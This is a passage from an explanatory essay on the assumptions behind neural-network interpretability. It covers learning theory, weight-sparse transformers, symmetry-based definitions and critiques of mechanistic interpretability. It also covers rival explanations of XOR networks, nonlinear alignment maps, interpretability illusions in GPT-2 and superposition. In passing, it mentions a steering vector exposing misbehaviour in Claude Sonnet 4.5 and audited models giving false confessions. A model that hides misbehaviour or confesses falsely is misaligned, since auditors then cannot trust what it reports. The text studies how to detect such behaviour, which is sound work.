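A developer with no record of success might want a guarantee that an assumption holds. On this view, a chain of supporting claims may end at a mathematical proof of the assumption or at a design that makes it true. Some critics of mechanistic interpretability reject both remedies because they think a large network may have no short mechanistic account, in which case securing the assumptions behind such accounts would be wasted effort.

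### A theory of what training produces

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, set out the programme for proving the assumptions. They call their hoped-for theory "learning mechanics", because it would describe how training moves a network's weights much as mechanics describes how forces move objects. The obstacle is complexity, but they are optimistic because researchers know the architecture, the data, the objective and the rule that updates the weights, and can record every weight and activation during training.

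They want the theory to formalise four assumptions that interpretability researchers often leave implicit:

- linear representability, that features correspond to meaningful directions in activation space;
- locality, that features and circuits sit in particular parts of the network;
- sparsity, that each feature or circuit matters on only a small fraction of inputs;
- compositionality, that complex computations consist of simpler ones.

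For each assumption, theorists would work out when it holds, when it fails, and whether it follows from the training process and the statistics of the data. Researchers could keep using an assumption in the meantime, but would eventually have to derive it. The chain would then end at a description of the training process, which nobody has to infer. Such derivations are a long way off. Simon and colleagues list the formal definition of a "feature" as an open problem, so theorists can't yet state the first assumption precisely enough to prove it.

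### Why the months form a circle

One result already predicts a structure that networks learn. Researchers had noticed that language models represent the months as points around a circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived the circle from how often the months occur near one another in text.

Their proof concerns word-embedding models, which are much simpler than transformers and give each word one fixed list of numbers. Let $P_i$ be how often word $i$ occurs and $P_{ij}$ how often words $i$ and $j$ occur close together. The table

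$$M_{ij} = 2 \cdot \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{P_{ij} + P_i P_j}$$

is positive where two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Karkada had already shown, with other colleagues, that these models learn the strongest patterns in this table (its leading eigenvectors). The new assumption is that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, so that January and February have the same value as November and December. Each row of the months' table is then the row above shifted by one place, and the patterns in such a table are always sine and cosine waves. If the association also fades exponentially with distance, the slowest wave is the strongest. The first two coordinates of month $m$, counted from 0 to 11, are therefore

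$$\left(a\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\ a\sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right)$$

which places the months 30° apart on a circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples in further dimensions.

The assumption is now about text instead of the inside of a network, so anyone can check it by counting words. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked it on 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. Calendar distance alone accounted for most of the variation between pairs of months ($R^2$ = 0.87), and neighbouring months lay a median of 31° apart in the first plane. The symmetry doesn't have to be intact for the circle to appear. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occurred together, the circle remained at moderate embedding sizes, because many other words also vary with the time of year.

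A theory of this kind can also correct a description. Two other researchers had reported that language models place stars and other celestial objects on a sphere, which takes three numbers per object. Storan and colleagues extended the theory from calendars to other symmetries, including rotations of the sky. The extended theory predicts further groups of five and seven numbers that describe finer variation across the sky. They reanalysed the activations and found these groups in five of the seven models.

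### How far the proofs reach

The proofs cover word embeddings, not transformers. Karkada and colleagues observed, but did not prove, that their predicted curves also matched the representations in large language models. Storan and colleagues claim only that such models "might be described by the same rule".

Even some of the observations are weaker than they look. For chords in Bach's chorales, Storan and colleagues predicted the embeddings from the symmetry of the music with a cosine similarity of 0.98. They reached 0.91 for ChordBERT, a transformer trained on chord sequences, but they calculated that prediction from similarities among ChordBERT's own activations, in a layer they chose because it showed the symmetry strongly. The result is evidence that the activations are symmetric, but much weaker evidence that the statistics of the music made them so.

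Proofs about how networks learn, rather than what they end up with, also concern small cases. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts the order in which a two-layer network acquires waves of different frequencies as it learns modular addition. Simon and colleagues concede that explaining a large language model from first principles will be a "heavy lift", but reply that partial theories can be useful long before then. Their best example is a rule for choosing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Theorists derived the rule by studying infinitely wide networks, and developers can use it to tune a small model and carry the setting over to a large one. But the theory doesn't fully explain why this works at the widths people use.

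This approach has limits besides size. A proof that a model represents the months as a circle doesn't establish that the model uses the circle to answer questions about dates, so researchers would still have to intervene on the model. The months also have a symmetry that is easy to write down, but nobody has one for deception. Simon and colleagues themselves say that learning mechanics will be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own.

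### Networks with most of their connections removed

Researchers can train networks to have simple parts instead of proving that ordinary networks have them. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using transformers similar to GPT-2 trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started by keeping all the weights and gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also zeroed about three-quarters of the activations at each point where one part of the network reads from or writes to another.

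A neuron in such a network can read from and write to only a few of the individual numbers, called channels, that make up the residual stream. Spreading one concept over many neurons would use up scarce connections, so training discourages it.

To test this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that still performed well when they fixed everything else at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense network that predicted code equally well overall. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged the network's performance on the task.

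Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, which took about a day each. They had picked these because they looked simple.

| Task | How the circuit works | Connections between its parts and the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string with the matching quotation mark | One neuron detects an opening mark and another registers its type; an attention head finds the mark and copies the type to the end | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
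| Close a flat or a nested list | One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far; another turns the average into a yes or no | 283 |
| Recall whether a variable is a set or a string | One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code sets its type; a later head looks up the name and retrieves the type | 100 |

The best evidence for any of these accounts is a mistake that Gao and colleagues predicted from the second. An average shrinks as more text dilutes it, so the network should treat a long nested list as flat. The complete network did fail on long nested lists, as did dense networks of similar ability. The prediction could easily have been wrong, and it concerned inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

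The last column of the table shows how much the accounts leave out. A part with many unexplained connections may have other functions, and some of the parts responded to unrelated things elsewhere in the training data. The circuits also fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces each value with any other that the explanation treats as equivalent. Sparse weights therefore make a network easier to interpret but don't guarantee that a given interpretation is correct. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be understood individually, which was not true of the dense model used for comparison.

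### The cost of sparsity and a bridge to ordinary networks

Sparser networks of the same total size predict text less well. Enlarging a network without adding nonzero weights improved its predictions and its readability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of comparable ability, partly because chips multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly and save little time when some of the numbers are scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse networks ever to match the most capable models.

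Developers will therefore keep deploying dense networks, and a readable sparse network helps explain them only if both work in the same way. Gao and colleagues tried to make them match by training a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" between them. Before each attention block and each MLP, one small map translates the dense network's activations into the sparse network's, and another translates in the opposite direction. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrids, in which one network starts the computation and the other finishes it, for reproducing the dense network's output.

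The researchers then changed a sparse-network channel that registers the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into a four-layer dense network. The dense network became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect on a second task was weaker but in the expected direction.

This is a promising start, but it brings back assumptions that the sparse design was supposed to remove. Gao and colleagues point out that each bridge amounts to an SAE whose features are the sparse network's activations. A claim about the dense network therefore depends on whether that SAE found the right directions. As with steering, a change that has the expected effect on the output also may not act on the mechanism the dense network normally uses.

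### Definitions based on symmetry

Sparse weights are only one idea of what makes a network readable. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) starts from the person who has to understand the model. Its central condition is that when the user translates the input into familiar terms and predicts the output, the prediction matches the model's actual output translated into those terms. Checking this for every input is impossible even for black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, because there are $2^{100}$ of them, or about $10^{30}$. Three further conditions make the task manageable: the model discards information irrelevant to its task, its concepts mean what the user means by them, and it takes a form the user can reason about.

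Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, use similar conditions to design models. For example, if enlarging an apple in a picture raises the user's judgement of its size, it must also raise the model's score for size. A designer can add such conditions to the training objective, which encourages the model to meet them, or build them into the architecture, which guarantees that it does. The researchers report that language models built this way performed as well as comparable opaque ones, and conclude that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. This is compatible with the serious drawbacks of sparse weights, because the conditions apply to concepts and predictions and don't require that a person can follow every connection.

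The guarantee depends on its premises about the user. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare changing the premises to changing Euclid's postulates, which yields a different but consistent geometry. A designer can prove that a model treats "dangerous request" as the premises require, but someone still has to test whether an auditor means the same thing by those words.

Earlier attempts to build in interpretability give reason for caution. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) argues that neither designing readable models nor explaining ordinary ones after training has had much success. Some early language models used attention weights that people could inspect. Researchers took a large weight to mean that a word was important, but the representation at each word's position already included information from other words. Another design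 chained together modules with names such as "find" and "filter", but each module was an ordinary network that might not do what its name suggested.

Madsen and colleagues describe three newer approaches: designing models so that an explanation's faithfulness is easy to measure, training models so that explanations of them become faithful, and having models produce an explanation along with each prediction. They want researchers to keep testing faithfulness under all three. The history of attention weights supports continued testing, since researchers could read the weights directly but the usual interpretation of them was wrong.

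### The case against mechanistic explanation

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott reject the whole search for mechanisms. They argue that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and behaviour emerges from the whole. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

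They also point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If so short an explanation were adequate, they argue, developers could presumably have built a far simpler model. A summary can describe a model's typical behaviour, but it loses the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

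Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that saliency maps, pictures of what activates a neuron, and SAEs each caused excitement and then disappointed. In 2023, DeepMind researchers needed months to find which parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla were involved in one task, and those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that funders should spend less on this research. They recommend representation engineering, which studies and alters patterns of activity across many neurons without explaining how individual neurons or circuits produce them.

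Simon and colleagues also think that tracking individual weights in a practical network is almost hopeless, and they look for laws about large numbers of weights, like the law that relates a gas's pressure to its temperature. But they expect to need research at several levels, with learning mechanics as the physics of networks, mechanistic interpretability as the biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality as the psychology. This is a better defence of learning theory than of circuit research, since a law about averages doesn't explain how a model performs a particular task.

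A more direct answer to the argument about size is that a researcher rarely needs to explain a whole model at once. A model far too large to summarise can still close quotation marks using nine connections. Mechanistic accounts can also reveal unusual cases. Gao and colleagues found the failure on long lists because they understood the circuit. But these examples come from small networks and easy tasks. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in capable models to be enormous, perhaps so large that people would need other AI systems to understand them, and they acknowledge that such behaviour might "fundamentally defy simple description".

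The record is more mixed than Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest. Some saliency methods passed Adebayo and colleagues' test, and the failures of the others are weak evidence about the search for circuits, because saliency maps don't identify mechanisms inside a network. But one of the field's main successes since Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote supports their advice. Anthropic's researchers used a steering vector to expose misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 without explaining any circuit.

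### What higher-level methods assume

Representation engineering avoids claims about individual neurons but relies on other assumptions. Suppose a researcher subtracts a model's average activation on dishonest statements from its average on honest ones, and calls the result the honesty direction. The researcher assumes that honesty corresponds to a direction, that the two sets of statements differ only in honesty, and that moving along the direction changes honesty itself. The first assumption is the linear representation hypothesis again. The third can fail badly, as it did when AuditBench's models made false confessions after being steered towards honesty.

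Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument for the higher level also has an untested step. They note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, and infer that researchers can learn little from individual components. But a network that still works without a part may normally rely on it, as GPT-2 small does on its Name Movers.

Meteorologists can work without tracing molecules partly because they can compare each forecast with the next day's weather. Researchers can similarly check claims about refusals by counting them, but they have no such check on whether a model would deceive people outside a test. There, they could apply Regnault's test of comparability by deriving a direction for honesty from each of several unrelated sets of statements and checking whether these directions classify new statements the same way. If the classifications differ, at least one of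 the directions represents something other than honesty.

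## Whether a network has only one correct explanation

Honesty directions from several unrelated datasets may classify new statements the same way. Concluding from this agreement that they capture how the model represents honesty assumes that there is only one correct description to find. If several incompatible explanations of a network pass every test a researcher applies, more tests of the same kind can't end the chain of supporting claims, because each new pass supports all the explanations equally.

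The possibility that a network has more than one correct explanation matters more to some of the five views than to others. A pragmatist can use whichever explanation works. The problem is more serious for someone who relies on agreement between findings, because agreement is good evidence only if wrong explanations tend to disagree. Tests on networks with a known algorithm also become harder to score. If such a network fits a second algorithm equally well, a method that reports the second one will seem to have failed. Anyone who wants assumptions proved would have to prove that only one explanation fits. A disclosure rule would require researchers to list uniqueness among their assumptions.

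### Small networks with thousands of explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that had learned exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Each explanation consisted of an algorithm made of logic gates and a list of which neurons hold each gate's result. They counted two explanations as incompatible if both served the same purpose and met the same standard, but used different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

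The researchers tried two strategies, one of which, circuit-first, began by running every possible subnetwork on its own and keeping those that computed XOR without error. For each neuron in these circuits, they then looked for a logic gate that matched its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

The algorithm-first strategy is to start with an algorithm and search for neurons that behave like its intermediate results when activations are swapped between inputs. Testing only two XOR algorithms on one network this way produced 159 perfect alignments, including some for each algorithm.

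When the researchers enlarged each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first counts are underestimates, because the search skipped the largest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

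Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search the whole network, but they found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers. Combining any of these with all of the earlier layers gives a perfect circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least that many.

Counting the circuits that pass a test exaggerates how much they disagree. A circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a separate circuit. A network with two parallel routes to the answer, like the toy case that Wang and colleagues described, contains two circuits that each reproduce the answer perfectly and are both part of the real mechanism. It is more informative to check whether two explanations that passed really conflict.

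### Two explanations of one circuit

Méloux and colleagues published detailed results for a second XOR network of the same size. One of its circuits uses two neurons in the first hidden layer, here called P and Q. The published thresholds imply that both neurons are most active when both inputs are 0 and least active when both inputs are 1.

| Inputs | Activation of P | Activation of Q |
|---|---|---|
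| 0, 0 | Above 0.321 | Above 0.693 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | Between −0.003 and 0.321 | Between 0.230 and 0.693 |
| 1, 1 | Below −0.003 | Below 0.230 |

To describe P as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose one threshold and treat every activation above it as "true". With the threshold at −0.003, P is true unless both inputs are 1, so its label is "not both". With the threshold at 0.321, P is true only when both inputs are 0, so its label is "neither". Q allows the same choice. Two of the interpretations that passed are therefore:

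- P means "not both", Q means "neither", and the later neurons compute "P and not Q".
- P means "neither", Q means "not both", and the later neurons compute "Q and not P".

Both accounts give the right answer on all four inputs, and they are equally simple. But at least one must be wrong, because they predict different outputs when a researcher runs the network on (0, 1) and replaces P's activation with its value from (0, 0). On the first account, "not both" is true for (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the output should stay at 1. On the second, "neither" changes from false to true, so the output should become 0.

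Unlike the circuit-first search, the algorithm-first search included such swaps. Every alignment that passed in this network put "not both" in Q, which counts against the first account. Twelve alignments still passed, spread over four algorithms. Some of the algorithms differ only in wording, since "at least one, but not both" is logically the same as "not (both or neither)". The alignments also disagree about location, which is more serious. "At least one", the opposite of "neither", could be in P or in the layer's third neuron, because swapping either neuron alone had all the predicted effects.

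Part of the trouble comes from describing P and Q as logic gates, which have only two values, when P and Q have three levels of activation. If the researchers had allowed the description "how many inputs are 1", they wouldn't have had to choose between "not both" and "neither".

### How an alignment search works

The swap in P is an interchange intervention, the kind of swap that causal abstraction relies on. The input on which the network runs is the base, and the one that supplies the replacement value is the source. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is

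$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output}}{\text{all swaps tried}}$$

Two binary inputs have four combinations, so there are 16 pairs of base and source inputs, and a perfect alignment has to match on all 16.

A larger network may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers can't simply try each neuron. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search to deal with this. It has six steps:

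1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, and a layer of the network.
2. Choose a type of alignment map $\phi$. This is a reversible function that rewrites the layer's activation $\mathbf{h}$ as a new list of the same length, with some positions reserved for the variable.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, apply $\phi$ to both activations, and copy the source's reserved numbers into the base's list.
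4. Convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$ and let the network finish its computation.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and adjust $\phi$ to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's.
6. Repeat this over many pairs, then measure IIA on pairs that the search didn't use.

The network's weights stay fixed, and only $\phi$ changes. Researchers usually restrict $\phi$ to a linear map, $\phi(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}$, where $\mathbf{W}$ rotates or reflects the activation space. A variable then corresponds to a set of directions, as expected under the linear representation hypothesis.

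### What an unrestricted map can do

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
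- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable for language models. They prove that the second almost certainly holds for a randomly initialised transformer with exact arithmetic, but concede the third can fail.

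XOR illustrates how the proof works. Suppose the map turns the activations for the four possible inputs into the codes (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), with the first number reserved for the algorithm's variable. Swapping that number from input 3 into input 1 gives (3, 1), a code that no input produces. There are 12 such mixed codes, and each identifies both the base and the source, which is enough to determine the algorithm's answer. The map can convert a mixed code back into any activation, so it can be built to use one that makes the network output that answer. IIA is then 1 for any XOR algorithm, because the map supplies activations that produce the algorithm's answers. The four unmixed codes must convert back to the original activations, so the network must still solve the task by itself.

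The proof shows that such a map exists but doesn't show that a search would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran searches with a reversible neural network as the map. They first used a small network trained to judge whether the items are equal in both of two pairs or in neither. With linear maps, IIA was much lower in the third layer than in the first, which seems to show where the network keeps its intermediate results. With nonlinear maps, however, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. On an untrained copy of the network, the most flexible map still reached an IIA of over 80%. But for an algorithm that first copies one of the items, IIA stayed at about 50% whichever map they used. The researchers attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps.

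A further experiment used indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the names. Only the two largest models learned the task, but nonlinear maps could align the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was perfect even for randomly initialised models. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they can't do the task. But interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is measured only on runs with a swap, and in those runs the map can presumably supply the answer that the model lacks.

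For the largest model, an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps' scores rose roughly with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they can't justify formally. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task too.

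A linear map can miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, but a sufficiently flexible map can find almost any variable, even one the network doesn't use.

### A misleading direction in two dimensions

Even a linear search can find a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. An example with two numbers is enough to reproduce it.

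Suppose part of a network has the activation $(a, b)$, and the later layers use only $b$. The activation is $(1, 0)$ when Mary's name comes first in the prompt and $(-1, 0)$ when John's does. So $a$ tracks the order of the names but has no effect. Changing $b$ could have an effect, but $b$ is 0 for both orders, so information about the order reaches the output by some other route.

Now patch from the Mary prompt into the John prompt along the diagonal direction $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The general formula is

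$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{John}} + (\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{h}_{\text{Mary}} - \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{h}_{\text{John}})\,\mathbf{v}$$

and here the result is

$$(-1, 0) + \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\tfrac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

Two checks suggest that $\mathbf{v}$ does not store the order of the names, even though $b$ has gone from 0 to 1 and changed the output. Patching the whole activation gives $(1, 0)$, which leaves $b$ at 0 and the output unchanged. Patching along $b$ alone also leaves the output unchanged, because $b$ is 0 for both prompts.

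Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to look for the order of the names in one MLP layer between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this layer. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues ran the same search on the residual stream after the layer. The table shows how far each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average, which was the intended effect of the patch.

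| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction, minus the part that has no effect downstream | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect disappeared under both checks. It remained in the residual stream, but there "no effect downstream" means only that the part in question has no direct effect on where the three Name Movers attend. Such illusions can easily arise in MLP layers. This one turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output.

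In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute the word "illusion". They argue that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, and that the cases found in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The two-number example shows why the definition is open to dispute. The activation $(1, 0)$ is also the sum of $(½, ½)$, which raises $b$ by a half, and $(½, -½)$, which lowers it by a half. One could therefore say that the network stores the order of the names twice, in two signals whose effects on $b$ cancel, and that patching along $\mathbf{v}$ changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues discuss this reading and acknowledge that in a toy network like this one, rotating the axes can swap the illusory direction and the genuine one.

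They consider the reading implausible for real models, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain a pair of signals that cancel each other. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. This supports their view, because training can't have put such a pair into random weights.

The two groups also want different things from an explanation. According to Méloux and colleagues, part of the reply was that the explanation still allows prediction and control. Someone who wants to change GPT-2's answer can use the direction in the MLP layer. But under either reading, the direction does not explain how GPT-2 normally chooses a name, because patching the whole layer did not move the model towards the wrong name.

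### Whether stricter rules would leave one explanation

Restricting the search to linear maps excludes the codes in the XOR example, but it adds the assumption that the network stores information linearly. If the network stores some variable another way, the search may miss that variable. The restriction doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. The misleading direction in GPT-2 came from a linear search, and Méloux and colleagues found their 159 alignments by matching variables to groups of neurons, without learning any map.

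They suggest instead that an explanation should account for the whole network and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. This would help in the second XOR network, where one account puts "at least one" in P and the other puts it in the third neuron. If either account claims to be complete, it implies that swapping the other neuron does nothing. Both predictions are false, so neither account is complete. The two seemed tied only because the test allowed each to leave out the other neuron.

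Another proposal is to prefer the shortest explanation. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, give a version based on the number of bits needed to describe what a network computes:

$$L(\text{network}) = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{network} \mid \text{explanation})$$

The first term on the right is the length of the explanation, and the second is the length of the corrections needed to recover the network from it. The method selects the shortest explanation that keeps errors below a limit set by the user and is detailed enough to reconstruct each component it covers. With a strict limit, it would reject "not both" and "neither" as labels for P because those labels can't reproduce three levels of activation, whereas "how many inputs are 1" could.

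If the length of the map counts as part of the explanation, this rule also penalises maps that list every pair of inputs separately. But it also assumes that the shorter explanation is more likely to be true, and the ranking still depends on how simplicity is measured. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and abilities, and propose replacing human judgement with a measure computed from the model. Two explanations can also be equally simple, as with the two accounts of P and Q. Méloux and colleagues report that they couldn't use simplicity to single out one explanation in their experiments, and doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a different account.

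Testing on new inputs requires no assumption about how the network stores information. In an additional experiment, Sutter and colleagues searched for an alignment map using one set of names and tested it on another. The map's IIA was low, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names. In their main experiments, maps had succeeded on new prompts, so the result depends on how the new inputs differ from the old ones. The researcher has to assume that they differ in whatever a false explanation might depend on.

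Testing on new inputs also doesn't expose every false explanation. Makelov and colleagues tested their misleading direction on prompts with new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and it still worked. It didn't depend on memorising names, so new names couldn't reveal the problem. A network that computes XOR has only four possible inputs, so the only new inputs to test are noisy versions of those four.

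A fourth response is to accept several explanations. Physicists can describe the same moving body with Newton's forces or with Lagrange's equations, which use energies, without having to decide which is correct. Similarly, one account of a network might describe its algorithm and another the geometry of its activations. This response adds no assumption about the network, and it is right when the explanations answer different questions. But Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations that answer the same question. The two accounts of P and Q predict opposite outputs for the same swap, so someone who wants to edit the network needs to know which prediction is right.

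### An experiment on a large model

The counts from XOR networks don't establish how serious the problem is in large language models, because nobody can list every possible explanation of a model that size. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at larger scales, but say that someone would have to demonstrate this and explain why.

Researchers could test this assumption by comparing rival explanations of one behaviour of the same large model. Several teams would work independently, using different methods, until each had an explanation that passed the usual tests. Each team would then have to predict the results of swaps anywhere in the model, including in parts that its explanation leaves out. To decide between the explanations, the teams would run the swaps for which their predictions differ, such as the swap in P above, on inputs that nobody had used before.

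The experiment would need two controls. The first is a randomly initialised copy of the model, on which no account should do well. The second is a model of similar size trained to follow a known algorithm, on which the account that describes that algorithm should do best. Without the second control, a failure to find a best account might only mean that the methods are too weak.

If one account predicted the results of the decisive swaps much better than its rivals, and new teams kept arriving at it, researchers would have good reason to treat it as the only correct account at that level of detail, although a rival nobody had thought of could still exist. If different accounts were more accurate on different swaps, each would be at most partly right. If two accounts predicted the same result for every swap, no experiment of this kind could distinguish them, and the choice between them would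 depend on their intended use.

No account of a large model is likely to predict every swap correctly, so the teams would have to agree beforehand how much more accurate one account must be to be judged better. They would also have to agree on what to swap. If they swapped only whole attention heads, they couldn't discover that the model's real units are smaller than a head or spread across several.

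## Whether networks have natural units of meaning

Before running a swap experiment, researchers must decide which parts of the network to swap. Ideally they would choose its natural units, parts that each have one meaning and that the network computes with. Neurons were the obvious candidates until 2020, when a few puzzling examples led many researchers to doubt them. The theory of superposition explained the examples, and researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would recover the natural units. In October 2026, one of the people who had found the examples argued that he and most of the field had misread them.

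### The neuron for cats and cars

InceptionV1 is an image-recognition network that Google released in 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied its neurons one at a time and could interpret many of them. They could see, for example, how the network builds a dog-head detector from detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. But neuron 4e:55 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and nobody could think of a concept that covered the two.

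They also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of neurons that otherwise responded to dogs. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they thought the car feature was hidden in a combination of dog neurons, from which later layers could recover it.

Superposition became the leading explanation for both findings. A network with fewer neurons than useful features can represent two unrelated features with the same neuron, as long as they rarely occur together. Few photographs show both a cat's face and the front of a car, and other neurons can indicate which one is present. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates the idea with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so this code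 represents no more concepts than assigning one to each neuron, but 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs.

If the theory is right, which features share a neuron is largely accidental, because many other groupings would have worked about as well. Studying a single neuron would then reveal little, and researchers would have to separate the features before they could study anything else.

### What the toy models showed

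The main demonstration came in 2022 from *Toy Models of Superposition*. The researchers made up a list $\mathbf{x}$ of features, most of them zero on any given example, and trained a small network to squeeze the list into fewer numbers $\mathbf{h}$ and then rebuild it:

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and each column of $\mathbf{W}$ is the direction that stores one feature. The network had five features to store and only two numbers in $\mathbf{h}$. When features were often active, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not store the other three. When features were rarely active, it stored all five in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

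Neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so a feature with strength 1 also produces a false reading of about 0.31 for each neighbour. A negative offset $\mathbf{b}$ pushes that reading below zero, where ReLU removes it, and slightly longer directions make up for the offset's effect on the correct feature. When two features are active at once, their false readings can add up and cause mistakes. Two or more features coincide in 81% of examples if each is active half the time, but in only 2.3% if each is active 5% of the time. In the second case, storing all five is worth the occasional mistake.

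The experiment shows that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but it assumes conditions that real networks may not face. The researchers decided in advance what the features were, made them outnumber the available dimensions, and rewarded the network for recovering each one separately. In the basic version, the features were also independent. Independent features have nothing in common, so the network couldn't replace two of them with a more general concept, as a real network might replace "sports car" and "van" with "car". The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a real network with too few dimensions would pack unrelated features together or learn more general ones.

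In the basic version, $\mathbf{h}$ has no nonlinearity, so it contains directions but no neurons in the usual sense. Other experiments in the same paper added a nonlinearity and found neurons that served several features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes overlapping directions from neurons that serve several features. A network can have overlapping directions in one place and still have single-purpose neurons in another.

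### Why superposition led to sparse autoencoders

If a network has packed its features together, a branch of mathematics called compressed sensing suggests that researchers can unpack them. Suppose that only $k$ of $m$ features are active at a time. Under suitable conditions, a list of $n$ measurements is enough to recover all of them if

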